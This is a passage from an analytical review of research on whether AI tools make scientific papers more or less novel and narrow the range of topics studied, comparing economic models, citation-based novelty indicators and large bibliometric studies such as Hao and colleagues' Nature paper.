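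More automation reduces distance when this growing penalty outweighs the direct help that AI gives to distant combinations, and increases it when the help is greater. If bold discoveries create no more opportunities for followers than modest ones do, the penalty disappears and more automation never reduces the distance firms choose.

### What the simulations show

In the baseline simulation, where λ is 2, distance rises until AI performs about 80% of research tasks, then falls. Knowledge growth keeps accelerating throughout because there are more firms and they succeed more often. In an alternative simulation, bold discoveries bring larger gains but open more opportunities for rivals, and additional firms interfere less with one another. Distance then peaks when AI performs only about 25% of tasks, and knowledge growth peaks at about 70%.

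The size of the fall matters as much as its existence. Solving the published equations with the parameter values in the paper gives these distances:

| | Almost no AI | At the peak | Almost full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Alternative | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.04 |

In the baseline case, the fall is only about 1%, too small to show in the rounded figures, and firms that automate everything still choose a distance almost twice that of firms without AI. In the alternative case, full automation cuts distance to well under half of what firms would choose without AI. Bazzichi and colleagues describe their comparison of parameter values as illustrative and did not estimate the values from data, so the model can't be used to tell which case is closer to any real industry.

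When three of the parameters were varied one at a time, distance rose and then fell in almost every case. The exceptions were when discoveries created no extra opportunities for rivals and when congestion among firms was high. If AI becomes cheaper relative to labour as knowledge grows, more firms enter, distance falls and growth speeds up. If AI becomes relatively more expensive, distance rises but growth slows. Policies that make AI cheaper for everyone could therefore raise the number of discoveries while making each one less novel.

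Firms also reach less far than would be best for society, because they weigh their own profits against the risk of being replaced and ignore the value to others of later discoveries that build on theirs. Bazzichi and colleagues show that, with the number of firms and the level of automation held fixed, a slightly greater distance would raise welfare as long as an average discovery increases the stock of knowledge by less than about 172%, a condition that nearly any real discovery meets.

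With the baseline values and almost no AI, the distance that maximizes welfare is about 0.88, nearly nine times what firms choose. Once AI performs at least half of all tasks, the formulas imply that welfare keeps rising with distance without limit. That can't be right, because a firm that reached for ever more distant ideas would almost never succeed. This result suggests that the formulas exaggerate the opportunities that very bold discoveries create. The claim that firms are somewhat too cautious is more credible than any estimate of how much.

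### Duplicated effort among users of similar tools

An earlier version of the model, from March 2026, had a more dramatic result. As AI took over all research tasks, the chosen distance fell to zero. Bazzichi and colleagues obtained this by assuming that AI's power to support research is proportional to

$$\alpha^{\kappa}(1-\alpha)^{1-\kappa}$$

where κ is a number between 0 and 1. The expression rises with the automated share until α equals κ, then falls, and is zero at full automation. With κ at 0.5, for example, it is 0.5 when AI does half of the tasks, 0.3 when it does 90% and 0 when it does all of them.

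The streetlight effect and the "stepping-on-toes" effect motivated the assumption. In the second, which Bazzichi and colleagues take from a 2024 paper by Almeida and co-authors, researchers duplicate work because their AI tools suggest the same ideas. If three laboratories each test a different idea with a 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one idea works is about 66%. If one tool suggests the same idea to all three, the chance is 30%, and the laboratories have done the same work three times.

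The evidence so far can't separate the effects of AI's capability from those of its wide use. *AI Expands Scientists' Impact but Contracts Science's Focus* (2024) reports a narrower focus, but this could reflect either where the data are or what similar tools recommend.

The October version drops the assumed decline, so any fall in distance has to come from competition. This is an improvement, because the earlier result mostly restated the formula that produced it. The new version keeps a milder form of duplication, in which each additional firm lowers every other firm's rate of discovery. In the baseline, four times as many firms make only twice as many discoveries in total. But this congestion is the same whether or not firms share an AI tool. It also protects novelty, because new rivals add little to the speed of replacement and a bold firm can keep its monopoly for longer. If shared tools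 make firms converge, the current model leaves out one of the main reasons to expect AI to reduce novelty.

### Are scientists like competing firms?

In the model of Bazzichi and colleagues, firms are cautious about opening new fields because they lose their profits when others build on their inventions. Academic scientists gain citations when others build on their work, so the same feature would make them bolder, and the distance they choose should rise with AI more often than the simulations suggest. The model applies more directly to drug companies or chip designers, whose products replace one another.

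Some parts of academic life resemble the model. Scientists race to publish first, and newer results eventually draw attention away from older ones. Highly novel papers tend to win recognition late, so they would lose more of their rewards than conventional papers if AI sped up a field so much that readers moved on after two or three years. A scientist facing a tenure decision or a grant renewal would then have a reason to favor conventional work. This mechanism is plausible, but it depends on how long papers hold attention, which the model doesn't include.

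The scientists in Gans's model earn rewards according to how useful their results are, so they look more like academics. But a university rarely pays a biologist in proportion to how much a result helps doctors, and scientists may not know how well doctors' AI tools fill the gaps between results. Gans suggests that AI could show which questions decision-makers ask most, but warns that scientists might then crowd into those questions.

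### What data would test the models

Testing Gans's model requires a field where researchers can measure both the distance between results and the range of the AI. Protein structures are a good candidate, because biologists can compare proteins by sequence and check predictions against experiments. The model predicts that new experimental results will cluster near the edge of what the AI can predict, and that this cluster will move outwards when the AI improves. It also predicts that the distance between results will fall abruptly when an AI first becomes good enough to be worth adapting to. A smooth rise in novelty as AI improves would be evidence against the model.

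Gans proposes finding cases where a government or industry changes how it makes decisions, then checking whether scientists in related fields change direction. That design suits the model better than comparing AI papers with other papers, because it tracks the AI that decision-makers use.

To apply Bazzichi and colleagues' model, researchers would need to know what share of the work AI does. Existing studies mostly record only whether a paper uses AI. Ding and colleagues go into more detail by classifying papers by the role AI plays, but a paper that builds a new AI method does not necessarily automate more of its research than one that applies a finished model. Researchers could measure the distance between combined ideas using patent citations or text similarity, as Bazzichi and colleagues suggest.

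The best test would compare industries. More automation should increase the distance between combined ideas in industries where followers replace pioneers slowly, and eventually reduce it in those where bold inventions quickly attract rivals. If the distance fell just as much in industries where pioneers face no extra competition, the cause would have to be something else, such as the streetlight effect or shared tools.

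The existing studies can't establish whether the weak AI of 2001 to 2015 reduced novelty and the stronger AI since then has increased it, because they use different indicators, fields and definitions of AI. That pattern would reconcile their findings, but testing it would require following one indicator through the whole period. The indicator would have to measure distance without rising simply because a paper cites the source of its AI method.

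## Whether citing computer science counts as a new combination

A paper that cites an AI method, often from a computer science journal or conference, can score higher on a journal-based indicator of novelty even if the rest of the paper draws on the same knowledge as before. Optimists and pessimists about AI disagree first about whether this increase counts as novelty.

### One paper, three scores

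Suppose a team of cell biologists uses an image-recognition network to count dividing cells in microscope images. Their paper cites 20 cell-biology journals, an optics journal for its description of the microscope, and the computer-vision conference where the network first appeared. Cell biologists often cite all of these except the conference. No earlier paper has cited the conference together with any of three smaller cell-biology journals, and each of these three new pairs has a recombinant distance of 0.9. The optics journal and one of the cell-biology journals are also a new pair, with a distance of 0.5.

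A second team counts the cells by eye and cites no computer science. Its paper contains one new pair, which joins two cell-biology journals at a distance of 0.5. The first-time-pair indicator of Wang and colleagues, which adds up the distances of a paper's new pairs, gives these scores:

| References counted | Paper with the network | Paper without it |
|---|---|---|
| All journals | 3.2 | 0.5 |
| All except computer science | 0.5 | 0.5 |
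| Cell-biology journals only | 0 | 0.5 |

The paper with the network is far more novel by the first count, equally novel by the second and less novel by the third.

The health papers in Bianchini and colleagues' 2022 study show a similar reversal. With all journals counted and before any controls, neural-network papers had an average score of 0.81, against 0.74 for other papers. Without computer science journals the averages were 0.65 and 0.71, and with health journals alone they were 0.37 and 0.50. Removing computer science cut the share of papers with a new pair by 4 percentage points for neural-network papers and by less than 1 point for other papers, which closed a little over half of the gap between the two shares.

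### Borrowed methods as recombination

There is a good argument for counting an imported AI method as part of a new combination. If novelty comes from combining existing pieces of knowledge, a method is one of those pieces. A rule that ignored materials science would give Denk and Horstmann's microscope paper a novelty score of zero, and ignoring computer science does the same to the first biology paper that used a network developed for photographs to analyse images of cells.

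Removing only computer science is also unfair to AI users. A team would still get credit for borrowing a statistical test from economics or an assay from chemistry, but not for borrowing a neural network. Equal treatment would require removing the references that supplied each paper's methods, and a list of cited journals doesn't show which ones those are.

The argument against counting citations to computer science is that they make the comparison partly circular. A paper is in the AI group because it uses an AI method, and citing that method raises its novelty score. Bianchini and colleagues removed computer science references for this reason.

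Whether a computer science citation marks a new combination also depends on timing. The first team to apply an image-recognition network to cells combines two bodies of knowledge and risks the method failing. By the time a hundredth team counts cells with the same network, the combination is no longer new, though the results may still be valuable. The sensible rule is to count a borrowed method while it is new and stop once it becomes routine. Neither including nor excluding all computer science references does this.

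### The first import and the hundredth

First-time-pair indicators follow this rule more closely than rarity indicators do. Once a paper has cited the computer-vision conference alongside a particular cell-biology journal, later papers get no credit for that pair. But 30 cell-biology journals allow up to 30 first-time pairs with that conference, and more become possible when a better network appears at a different conference, even if biologists use it for the same task.

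A pair counts as novel for much longer under rarity indicators such as commonness, the ratio of observed to expected pairs, which Ding and colleagues use. Suppose a year's reference lists contain 100 million pairs, of which 200,000 include the conference and 500,000 include a leading cell-biology journal. We would expect 200,000 × 500,000 / 100,000,000 = 1,000 pairs of the two by chance. If 100 papers cite both that year, commonness is 0.1, so the pair is still rated very unusual in the hundredth paper. Observed pairs match the expected number only when about 1,000 papers a year cite both.

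The growth of AI can postpone that point. If the number of papers citing both triples to 300 while the conference's total number of pairs also triples, to 600,000, the expected number rises to 3,000 and commonness stays at 0.1. Three times as many biologists use the method, but the combination looks as rare as before because other fields have adopted the method just as quickly.

Citing computer science also affects a paper's rarity score less when the reference list is longer. Two computer science references can determine the score of a paper with 25 references. Neural-network papers in the health study averaged 46 references. In a list of that length, two computer science references form 88 of the 1,035 pairs with the others, or 8.5%, which is too few to set a score based on the most unusual 10%. This may be why those papers were no more likely than others to have unusual pairs on the indicator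 of Uzzi et al., even with computer science included. An automatic effect is therefore possible in any sample, but it may be small in some.

If AI's advantage in novelty came only from importing methods from computer science, we would also expect it to shrink as a method spreads through a field. Bianchini and co-authors (2026) found instead that AI's contribution to novelty grew as AI became more widely adopted and embedded in a field's research. The continued arrival of new methods could explain some of this growth, but the finding suggests that AI users do more than repeat an old import.

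### Removing papers and removing references

When Ding and colleagues dropped every computer science paper from their sample, AI's advantage in creativity grew. The remaining papers kept their computer science references, so this check does not address mechanical citations.

Dropping those papers may even make the mechanical effect more prominent. The unusual pairs come from biologists, physicians and engineers who cite the computer-vision conference alongside journals in their own fields. A computer scientist who cites it alongside other computer science journals makes an ordinary pair. Removing the computer scientists therefore raises the share of researchers from other fields in the AI group, so one would expect a larger gap if their citations to computer science were driving the result.

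The health study left computer science journals out of its sample, but the neural-network papers still owed part of their novelty to computer science references. That part disappeared only when the study recalculated the scores without those references.

Even that step misses some methods imported from computer science. Bianchini and colleagues listed the 18 works that neural-network papers cited most, and four of them appeared in *Nature*, *Science* or the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Biologists routinely cite these journals, so a biologist who cites a *Nature* paper for a network forms no unusual pair, while one who cites an engineering conference paper may form several. The two biologists' papers could use the same network in the same way and get quite different novelty scores.

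Of the studies compared below, only the health study recalculates novelty without computer science references. Castro-Torres and colleagues provide the closest evidence across many fields. They find that computer science is the only outside field that AI users cite more, which suggests that removing it would shrink the novelty advantage in other fields too. Ding and colleagues could test this by deleting computer science outlets from every reference list and rerunning novelpy, the package they used to calculate their scores.

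If imports caused about half of the raw gap in the health study, they may have caused more than half of tool papers' lead in Ding and colleagues' study, because rarity indicators still score imports as novel after first-time-pair indicators stop doing so. This is a guess based on one field, and only the recalculation could confirm it.

### The main studies side by side

The studies differ in much more than their reference sets:

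| Study | Period | AI papers compared with | What counts as novel | References counted | AI papers' result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bianchini and colleagues, health study | 2001–2015 | Other papers in the same health journals | New journal pairs | All | No clear difference |
| Same | Same | Same | Same | All except computer science | No clear difference |
| Same | Same | Same | Same | Health only | Less novel |
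| Bianchini and colleagues, Commission study | 2000–2022 | Other papers in 80 fields | New words, phrases and pairs of them | None | Slightly more novel |
| Chen and colleagues | 2000–2021 | Other papers in 19 fields | Atypical journal pairs | All | More novel |
| Ding and colleagues | 2004–2024 | A random sample of other papers | Rare journal pairs | All | Much more novel |
| Same | Same | Same | New phrases | None | More novel |
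| Castro-Torres and colleagues | 1960–2024 | Works that don't use AI | Citations to outside fields | All | More to computer science only |

Differences in which cited journals are counted explain most of the disagreement about whether AI increases or reduces novelty. The only negative result is also the only one that excludes all journals outside the home field. When Bianchini and colleagues counted all journals, their estimates agreed in direction with those of Ding and colleagues and of Chen and colleagues. The other results don't measure new links between specialties within a single science, so they don't contradict the negative one.

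It does not explain the difference in size. The health study compares papers in the same journals and controls for narrow subject categories. Ding and colleagues control for only seven broad domains, one of which covers all of medicine. If radiologists use a lot of AI and have always cited physics and engineering, comparing them with surgeons would wrongly attribute those citations to AI. The rarity indicator and the later period could also widen the gap, and the published results are not enough to separate the three explanations.

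The measured effect can depend heavily on which groups are compared. *AI and Supercomputing are Powering the Next Wave of Breakthrough Science* (2025) covers more than five million publications from 2000 to 2024 in 27 fields and reports that papers combining AI with supercomputing are up to three times more likely than conventional work to introduce new concepts. The Commission study, which looked at AI in general, found much smaller increases. Teams with access to a supercomputer probably differ from other teams in funding, size and ambition, so a threefold difference is weak evidence of what AI adds.

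*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024) avoids the problem of references by measuring the range of topics a batch of papers covers. It found that batches of papers using AI covered a narrower range, but each of those papers could still contain more new combinations.

### How well the indicators agree

The indicators may be poor guides to novelty. *New and atypical combinations* (Fontana, Iori and colleagues, 2020) tested the two main approaches to measuring it on 230,854 articles from eight American Physical Society journals, published between 1985 and 2005. It compared the scores with those from a randomised citation network, with established measures of interdisciplinarity and with later citations. It also checked whether the indicators picked out articles behind Nobel Prizes and articles the society had named as milestones.

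The first-time-pair approach had difficulty telling novel articles from others. The rarity approach overlapped with interdisciplinarity, so it partly detects papers that cite several fields. Fontana and colleagues concluded that researchers should reassess the policy evidence drawn from both.

A biology paper that cites computer science is interdisciplinary by definition, so a rarity indicator may score it as novel only because its reference list spans two fields. The pessimistic result from health research depends on an indicator that did poorly at identifying novel physics. These tests do not rule out either indicator, because physics is only one field and a milestone article can be important without combining distant ideas.

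### What authors think of their own papers

*State of the Art of Novelty Indicators* (Shibayama, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared seven indicators with authors' own judgements. Two surveys asked corresponding authors in seven fields, from agricultural science to physics, about one of their recent papers and received 2,226 responses, a 9.3% response rate. Authors said whether the paper was novel in what it created (such as a method), discovered or explained. They also said whether other papers could easily replace it and whether it had opened a topic that had no active debate.

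The table shows how the odds of a positive answer change when a paper's score rises by one standard deviation within its field. An odds ratio of 1 means no relationship, and an asterisk marks a result significant at the 5% level.

| Indicator | Novel in some way | Hard to replace | New topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare journal pairs (Lee and colleagues) | 1.17* | 1.32* | 0.96 |
| Atypical journal pairs (Uzzi et al.) | 1.06 | 1.33* | 0.98 |
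| New phrase | 1.13* | 1.20* | 1.01 |
| New word | 0.99 | 1.05 | 0.98 |
| New pair of phrases | 1.13* | 1.37* | 1.02 |
| Distance from earlier papers (Yin et al.) | 1.33* | 1.17* | 1.18* |

These relationships are weak. If half of all papers with an average score are novel according to their authors, the share rises to only about 54% for papers one standard deviation higher on the indicator that Ding and colleagues use, and to 57% for the best indicator in the table, the distance between a paper's text and earlier papers. Shibayama and colleagues advise using the indicators on groups of papers, where individual errors tend to cancel out. Averaging helps less with mechanical citations, because they push AI papers' scores in the same direction.

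New phrases were related to authors' judgements of whether their papers were novel, but new words were not, so the Commission study's results for phrases deserve more weight than its result for words. Its measure of semantic distance also appears to be a weaker version, from Arts and colleagues, that had no significant relationship with those judgements.

Counting how often later papers reuse a new phrase worked no better than checking whether the phrase was new, which weakens the case for making reuse a condition of novelty. The indicators also did badly at identifying papers that contradict mainstream views, and some worked in only a few disciplines. The survey did not test the first-time-pair indicator, so it doesn't help to judge the health study.

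The indicators rank differently when tested against Nobel Prizes. Shibayama and colleagues matched 684 papers by laureates with papers by other scientists from the same journal and year. The odds ratio was 5.6 for new pairs of phrases, but about 1.4 for both rare journal pairs and distance from earlier papers, which was the best indicator in the survey. Prizes also reward influence and importance, so an indicator can do well on this test without measuring novelty. Shibayama and colleagues consider such comparisons a weak form of validation, although earlier work often relies on them.

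Authors' ratings have weaknesses too, since few people call their own work unoriginal and most of those invited to the survey didn't respond. But the survey's division between creating, discovering and explaining is useful in the dispute about AI. A biologist who imports a neural network might claim a new method without claiming a new discovery, and a single novelty score doesn't distinguish the two. Some newer indicators come closer to distinguishing them by using a paper's full text to separate its research question from its method and then scoring the combination. With such an indicator, the first team's use of a network to count cells could score as novel and the hundredth team's as not novel, without anyone having to decide which journals belong to computer science.

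Ratings by independent experts could be a better benchmark. RAND's *Metascience Novelty Indicators Challenge*, a competition that began in September 2025, tested automatic measures of novelty against more than 40,000 experts' ratings of nearly 38,000 publications. Researchers could score the AI papers in such a collection with and without computer science references and see which scores are closer to the experts' ratings.

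## Whether gains for single papers narrow the range of topics studied

Even a perfect indicator would measure the novelty of only one paper at a time. AI could make every paper more novel and still narrow the range of topics studied, if scientists all found their new combinations in the same few areas.

Suppose six medical researchers each study a different disease with the usual methods of their specialty. All six then switch to detecting tumours in scans, because there are plenty of images to train an AI on. One borrows an image-sharpening method from astronomy, and the others borrow methods from ecology, acoustics, linguistics, materials science and traffic forecasting. Nobody has combined any of these fields with tumour detection before.

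| | Papers with a new combination | Diseases studied |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 0 of 6 | 6 |
| After | 6 of 6 | 1 |

Novelty per paper has risen as far as it can, but five diseases no longer have a researcher. This may also reduce novelty later, because new results on six diseases could be combined across 15 pairs of different diseases, while new results on only one disease allow no such combinations.

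### Finding AI papers among 41 million

The largest study of this question is *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, which Qianyue Hao, Fengli Xu, Yong Li and James Evans published in *Nature* in January 2026. They analyzed 41,298,433 papers from OpenAlex, published between 1980 and 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They left out computer science and mathematics because those fields develop AI methods themselves.

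To find the papers that use AI, they first trained BERT, an early language model, on papers from eight AI journals and conferences. They then trained it again on papers from other venues where its average rating of a paper's likelihood of involving AI was above 80%. They used one copy of the model for titles and another for abstracts, and averaged the outputs. This method flagged 310,957 papers, or 0.75% of the total.

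Twelve experts checked the method on 1,320 papers, with three judging each paper independently, and they agreed with one another almost perfectly. Measured against their verdicts, the model had an F1 score of 0.875, where 1 is perfect. This score combines the share of flagged papers that use AI with the share of AI papers that the model flags. Hao and colleagues report that the model wrongly flagged one geology paper because of the words "representing" and "deep".

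The F1 score is a better measure of the model's accuracy on the sample than on the whole database. The results for small groups of papers are possible only if the sample contained a much higher share of AI papers than the database's 0.75%. If the model wrongly flagged 0.2% of ordinary papers, it would mislabel two or three in the sample but about 82,000 in the database, more than a quarter of all the papers counted as AI. Because these errors put ordinary papers in the AI group, they are more likely to hide a difference between the groups than to create one.

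The model also misses papers that use AI without saying so in the title or abstract, as Hao and colleagues acknowledge. Castro-Torres and colleagues give a rough idea of how many. In 347,522 articles from *PLOS ONE*, they found AI methods in 2.1% of abstracts but in 7.6% of full texts. The second figure may be somewhat too high, because they did not check the full-text results for false positives. Even so, a study based on abstracts probably includes many papers that use AI in its non-AI comparison group.

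The definition of AI is also broad. Support vector machines and principal component analysis are among the methods named most often in the AI papers, and logistic regression is in the top 15. A reader of Programmable Mutter, political scientist Henry Farrell's newsletter, objected that some of these are decades-old statistical techniques, so the study may be picking up long-term trends that have little to do with AI. Castro-Torres and colleagues list logistic regression and principal component analysis as conventional methods. An abstract that names one of these older techniques may also describe a neural network, so the method counts don't show how many of the papers use only older techniques.

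### Gains for papers and careers

On average, AI papers received 98.70% more citations a year than other papers. Scientists who adopted AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't and received 4.84 times as many citations. In physics, according to Physics World's *Using AI boosts scientific productivity and career prospects, finds study* (2026), adopters received 183 citations a year and non-adopters 51. Junior scientists who used AI took an average of 7.33 years to lead a project, compared with 8.70 years for those who didn't.

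These ratios would favour AI adopters even if AI had no effect, because scientists who write more papers are more likely to count as adopters. In the career analysis, a scientist is an adopter if any of their papers uses AI, and the same rule probably applies to the other figures. If each paper had a 0.75% chance of using AI, a scientist with 5 papers would have about a 4% chance of being an adopter, and one with 100 papers would have a 53% chance.

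The gains are much smaller when similar scientists are compared. Hao and colleagues matched 11,019 scientists who first used AI in the third year of their careers with 1,926 who had similar citation counts up to then but never used AI. By the tenth year, the AI users received 24.45% more citations a year. In a second comparison, which matched scientists on early productivity, the AI users published 9.61% more papers. AI may well have helped these scientists, but most of the threefold and fivefold differences seem to come from differences between the scientists who adopt AI and those who don't.

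### Measuring the range of topics

To measure breadth, Hao and colleagues used SPECTER 2.0, a language model trained on scientific papers and the citations between them. It converts a paper's title and abstract into 768 numbers, which serve as the paper's position in a space where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They drew 1,000 AI papers at random from a discipline, averaged their positions to find the centre c, and measured the distance from there to the farthest paper:

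$$\text{Knowledge extent} = \max_{i}\,\lVert p_i - c\rVert$$

Here p_i is the position of paper i. They repeated the draw 1,000 times, did the same for papers without AI, and compared the medians. The batches must be the same size because a larger batch is more likely to include a remote paper.

Hao and colleagues found that the knowledge extent of AI papers was 4.63% lower than that of non-AI papers. It was lower in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of over 200 subfields. AI papers were also less evenly spread over the space, as measured by entropy.

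Their summary describes this result as a 4.63% fall in the "collective volume of scientific topics studied". The figure is the difference between two distances, not the share of topics that scientists abandoned. Each distance depends on a single paper, the one farthest from the centre. The entropy result is reassuring on that point because it uses every paper in the batch.

### Two batches of papers from the same science

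Hao and colleagues compare a batch of AI papers with a batch of other papers. They do not compare science with AI to science without it, although the word "shrinks" suggests that they do.

Suppose a discipline publishes 1,000 papers a year on 100 topics, and 50 of those papers use AI and cover only 5 topics. If scientists wrote the 50 papers in addition to their usual work, the discipline still covers 100 topics. If they instead gave up ten topics that nobody else was studying to write them, it covers 90. The AI papers have the same knowledge extent in both cases, so that measure can't distinguish them. AI papers make up only 0.75% of actual papers, so their effect on the breadth of science so far is probably small either way, though their share is rising fast.

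Papers that share any method may also cover less ground than papers in general. Papers that use electron microscopes presumably cover fewer subjects than the rest of science, but that does not mean microscopes narrow science. Hao and colleagues identified nanotechnology papers by their titles and found that these, unlike AI papers, eventually lose their lead in citations. They did not report the knowledge extent of the nanotechnology papers, which would have shown whether a gap of 4.63% is unusual for a new technology.

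### Whether shared vocabulary pulls AI papers together

Another reader of Programmable Mutter, who signs as Conor and works at Google DeepMind, objected that the model that finds AI papers selects those with shared terms such as "neural network". SPECTER then uses the same titles and abstracts, so it may place these papers close together even if their topics differ.

Shared words affect the knowledge extent only if they displace differences between papers. If AI terms moved every AI paper the same distance in the same direction, the centre would move with them and the knowledge extent would stay the same. Displacement can happen because a fixed set of numbers summarises the whole abstract, so the more an abstract says about its method, the less its position may reflect its subject.

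A small effect of this kind would be enough to produce the measured gap of 4.63%. Suppose an ordinary paper's position depends only on its subject, while an AI paper's position is a weighted average, with 95.37% of the weight on its subject and 4.63% on a point that all AI papers share. The knowledge extent of AI papers would then be 4.63% lower, even if they covered the same subjects as other papers. In an abstract of 200 words, 4.63% is about nine words. Real positions are not simple averages, and AI papers use many different methods, which weakens the pull toward a shared point. The calculation shows only that vocabulary could account for a gap this small.

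Hao and colleagues repeated their analysis with each paper represented by 135 numbers instead of 768, with another measure of distance, with only the papers that also appear in the Web of Science, and with only papers published since 2023. They also divided the papers into ten tiers by the amount of data, funding or earlier impact of their topics. AI papers covered a narrower range of topics in every check, but none of the checks in the methods section or supplement removed the AI terms from titles and abstracts.

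Deleting the AI terms, or whole sentences about methods, and recalculating the positions would test this, but would probably not remove the whole effect of a shared method. SPECTER also learned from citations, so it tends to place two texts close together if similar papers cite one another, and AI papers in different fields often cite the same computer science.

Farrell's reply to Conor did not address the point about vocabulary. He reads Evans and his co-authors as criticising how scientists now use AI, not as arguing that AI must weaken discovery. Evans similarly told Zhao (2026), in *AI has supercharged scientists—but may have shrunk science*, "I don't think this is how AI has to shape science." This responds to the objection that the study is too gloomy about AI's future, but not to doubts about its measurement.

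### Less contact between follow-on papers

Follow-on engagement is the second collective measure. It records how far the papers that cite a work also cite one another. If n papers cite a work and there are k citations among them, then

$$\text{Engagement} = \frac{2k}{n(n-1)}$$

A work with 10 citing papers allows 45 citations among them. If 9 of those exist, engagement is 20%.

Engagement was 22% lower for AI papers than for others. Hao and colleagues compare the resulting citation pattern to a star, in which many papers cite one popular work but few cite each other, whereas a new field usually forms a dense network. They call the groups around popular topics "lonely crowds".

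However, they also found that the papers citing an AI paper ranged 3.46% more widely around it than the papers citing other work. Conor interprets this to mean that AI research produces tools useful to many kinds of scientists, which would widen science. On this view, the two findings are compatible, because a plant biologist and a cancer researcher who both use AlphaFold will cite it but have little reason to cite each other. Low engagement could therefore be a sign of a general-purpose tool as easily as a sign of crowding.

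Engagement also tends to fall as a work gains citations, because the number of possible links among the citing papers grows much faster than their reference lists. If each citing paper cites two of the others on average, a work with 20 citing papers has 40 of 190 possible links, an engagement of 21%. A work with 40 citing papers has 80 of 780, or 10%. AI papers receive about twice as many citations as others, and Hao and colleagues describe no adjustment for this. The difference in citations could account for the whole 22% gap.

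Hao and colleagues infer that scientists who are unaware of each other sometimes do nearly the same research. Their evidence comes from 590 million pairs of papers that cite the same work. In about 52 million of these pairs, one paper also cites the other. Pairs without such a citation were typically farther apart in subject, by 18.11% at the median, but the closest of them were 76.51% closer than the closest pairs with one.

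That is plausible, but there were about ten times as many unlinked pairs, and the smallest distance in a larger group tends to be smaller anyway. The comparison also covers follow-on papers in general, so it is relevant to AI only if the gap in engagement is real.

### Topics and outside citations in 46 fields

Castro-Torres and colleagues measured concentration using the topic that OpenAlex assigns to each work, rather than text positions. For each group of works, they calculated the share in its five largest topics. In most of their 46 fields, this share was about 20 percentage points higher for works that use AI than for other works. The gap was smaller in a few fields, including education and nursing, but works that use AI were more concentrated in every field. Works that use other methods were no more concentrated than works that report no method.

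This independent result makes it more likely that AI papers do cluster, and its 20-point difference is much more striking than 4.63%. But the shares are raw percentages from groups of very different sizes, and a small group can look concentrated because it has too few papers to cover many topics. Hao and colleagues avoided this problem by drawing batches of equal size.

Vocabulary may also affect the topic labels. Hao and colleagues found that "Artificial Intelligence" and "Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition" were among the most common OpenAlex labels on AI papers in the natural sciences, so a paper on tumours and a paper on earthquakes can share a label because of their method.

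The evidence on links between fields is clearer. Almost 75% of works that use AI cite at least one work in computer science, compared with under 30% of other works. Both groups cite other outside fields about equally often, except in a few health fields, including cardiology, epidemiology and surgery, where works that use AI cite them more often. Castro-Torres and colleagues say these exceptions need further research.

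Real AI papers therefore seem to cluster like the six researchers in the example, but they mostly borrow from the same outside field. That would make their combinations less varied than those in the example.

AI works' use of conventional statistics is weaker evidence of limited change. Between a third and a half of them mention linear models, compared with about a quarter of works that use other methods. But researchers often run a simple model alongside a neural network to see whether the network does better.

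### What citations show about novelty

A highly cited paper is not necessarily novel, and several details of the citation record suggest that much of AI papers' success comes from something other than novelty.

AI papers gain citations faster than others from the start, and their yearly counts fall faster after the peak. Highly novel papers, by contrast, usually gain citations slowly at first. AI papers also scored lower on disruption, a measure that is high when later papers cite a work without citing the earlier research it built on. Hao and colleagues conclude that AI papers mainly develop existing fields and seldom open new ones.

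Citations to AI papers are also more concentrated than citations to other papers. The top 22.20% of AI papers receive 80% of the citations to AI papers. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every paper has the same number of citations and close to 1 when one paper has them all, is 0.754 for AI papers and 0.690 for others. A few highly cited papers therefore account for much of the average number of citations per AI paper.

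Citations also don't guarantee that the work is sound, since AI works are retracted at higher rates than other works in many fields. Castro-Torres and colleagues found one of the smaller gaps in dentistry, but even there the rate was 0.92 per 1,000 publications for AI works and 0.44 for others.

Hao and colleagues counted core citations, which mark work that a paper builds on, separately from superficial ones, and AI papers led in core citations too. Such papers are useful to other scientists, although controlled comparisons have found citation leads much smaller than 98.70%.

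### Why researchers might crowd together

Hao and colleagues attribute the clustering to a feedback loop. In Zhao's summary, popular problems lead people to build large data sets, the data make AI attractive, and successes with AI draw more scientists to the same problems. The streetlight effect, the tendency to search where it is easiest to look, would produce the same clustering.

The supplement offers some support. Across topics, the share of papers that use AI was correlated with the amount of data available, and the correlation rose from 0.24 before 2015 to 0.36 in the deep-learning years and 0.43 since 2023. Correlations with a topic's funding and its earlier citations were below 0.1. But Hao and colleagues estimated the amount of data by counting words such as "data" and "dataset" in titles and abstracts. People who train AI models often use those words, so AI papers may make a topic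 look rich in data.

They also found almost no correlation between a subfield's knowledge extent and its citations or disruption scores. They take this to mean that diversity does no harm. But narrower subfields also did no worse, so the study does not show that narrowing the range of topics is harmful. The argument that it is harmful depends on what science may be missing, which citation data can't measure.

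Evans described that concern to Riddle (2026), in *AI is helping individual scientists, study suggests — but not science*, a report for the American broadcaster NPR. He sees little loss if one scientist lets AI and existing data suggest a research direction, but "a public goods problem" if everyone does. He said research on subjects such as water scarcity and rare diseases could suffer.

The proposed remedies mostly follow from the data explanation. Zhicheng Lin, a psychologist who studies science, told Zhao that forcing scientists away from data-heavy methods would not help and that more fields need good data sets. Hao and colleagues want AI that helps scientists collect new kinds of observations, instead of only analysing existing ones. Both proposals assume that AI users would study a wider range of topics if good data covered more topics. If their work is narrow mainly because they share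 a method and its vocabulary, better data would do little to change the measured gap.

Riddle notes that a study of existing papers can't establish that AI caused the pattern. To find out whether AI draws scientists away from other problems, researchers need to know what the same scientists would have studied without it. The best opportunities to learn this come when a tool suddenly becomes available for some problems but not others.

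## Whether AI causes the differences: evidence from AlphaFold and drug discovery

Most of the evidence so far comes from comparing papers by scientists who use AI with papers by those who don't. Suppose a field has 200 adventurous scientists, who make a new combination in 50% of their papers, and 800 cautious ones, who make one in 20%. Half of the adventurous scientists adopt AI, but only a tenth of the cautious ones do, and AI doesn't change how any of them work. If each scientist writes one paper, 37% of the adopters' papers contain a new combination, compared with 24% of the others' papers. The 13-point gap comes entirely from who adopted AI. If the cautious scientists had been more likely to adopt it than the adventurous ones, AI would seem to reduce novelty.

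### How adopters differ from other scientists

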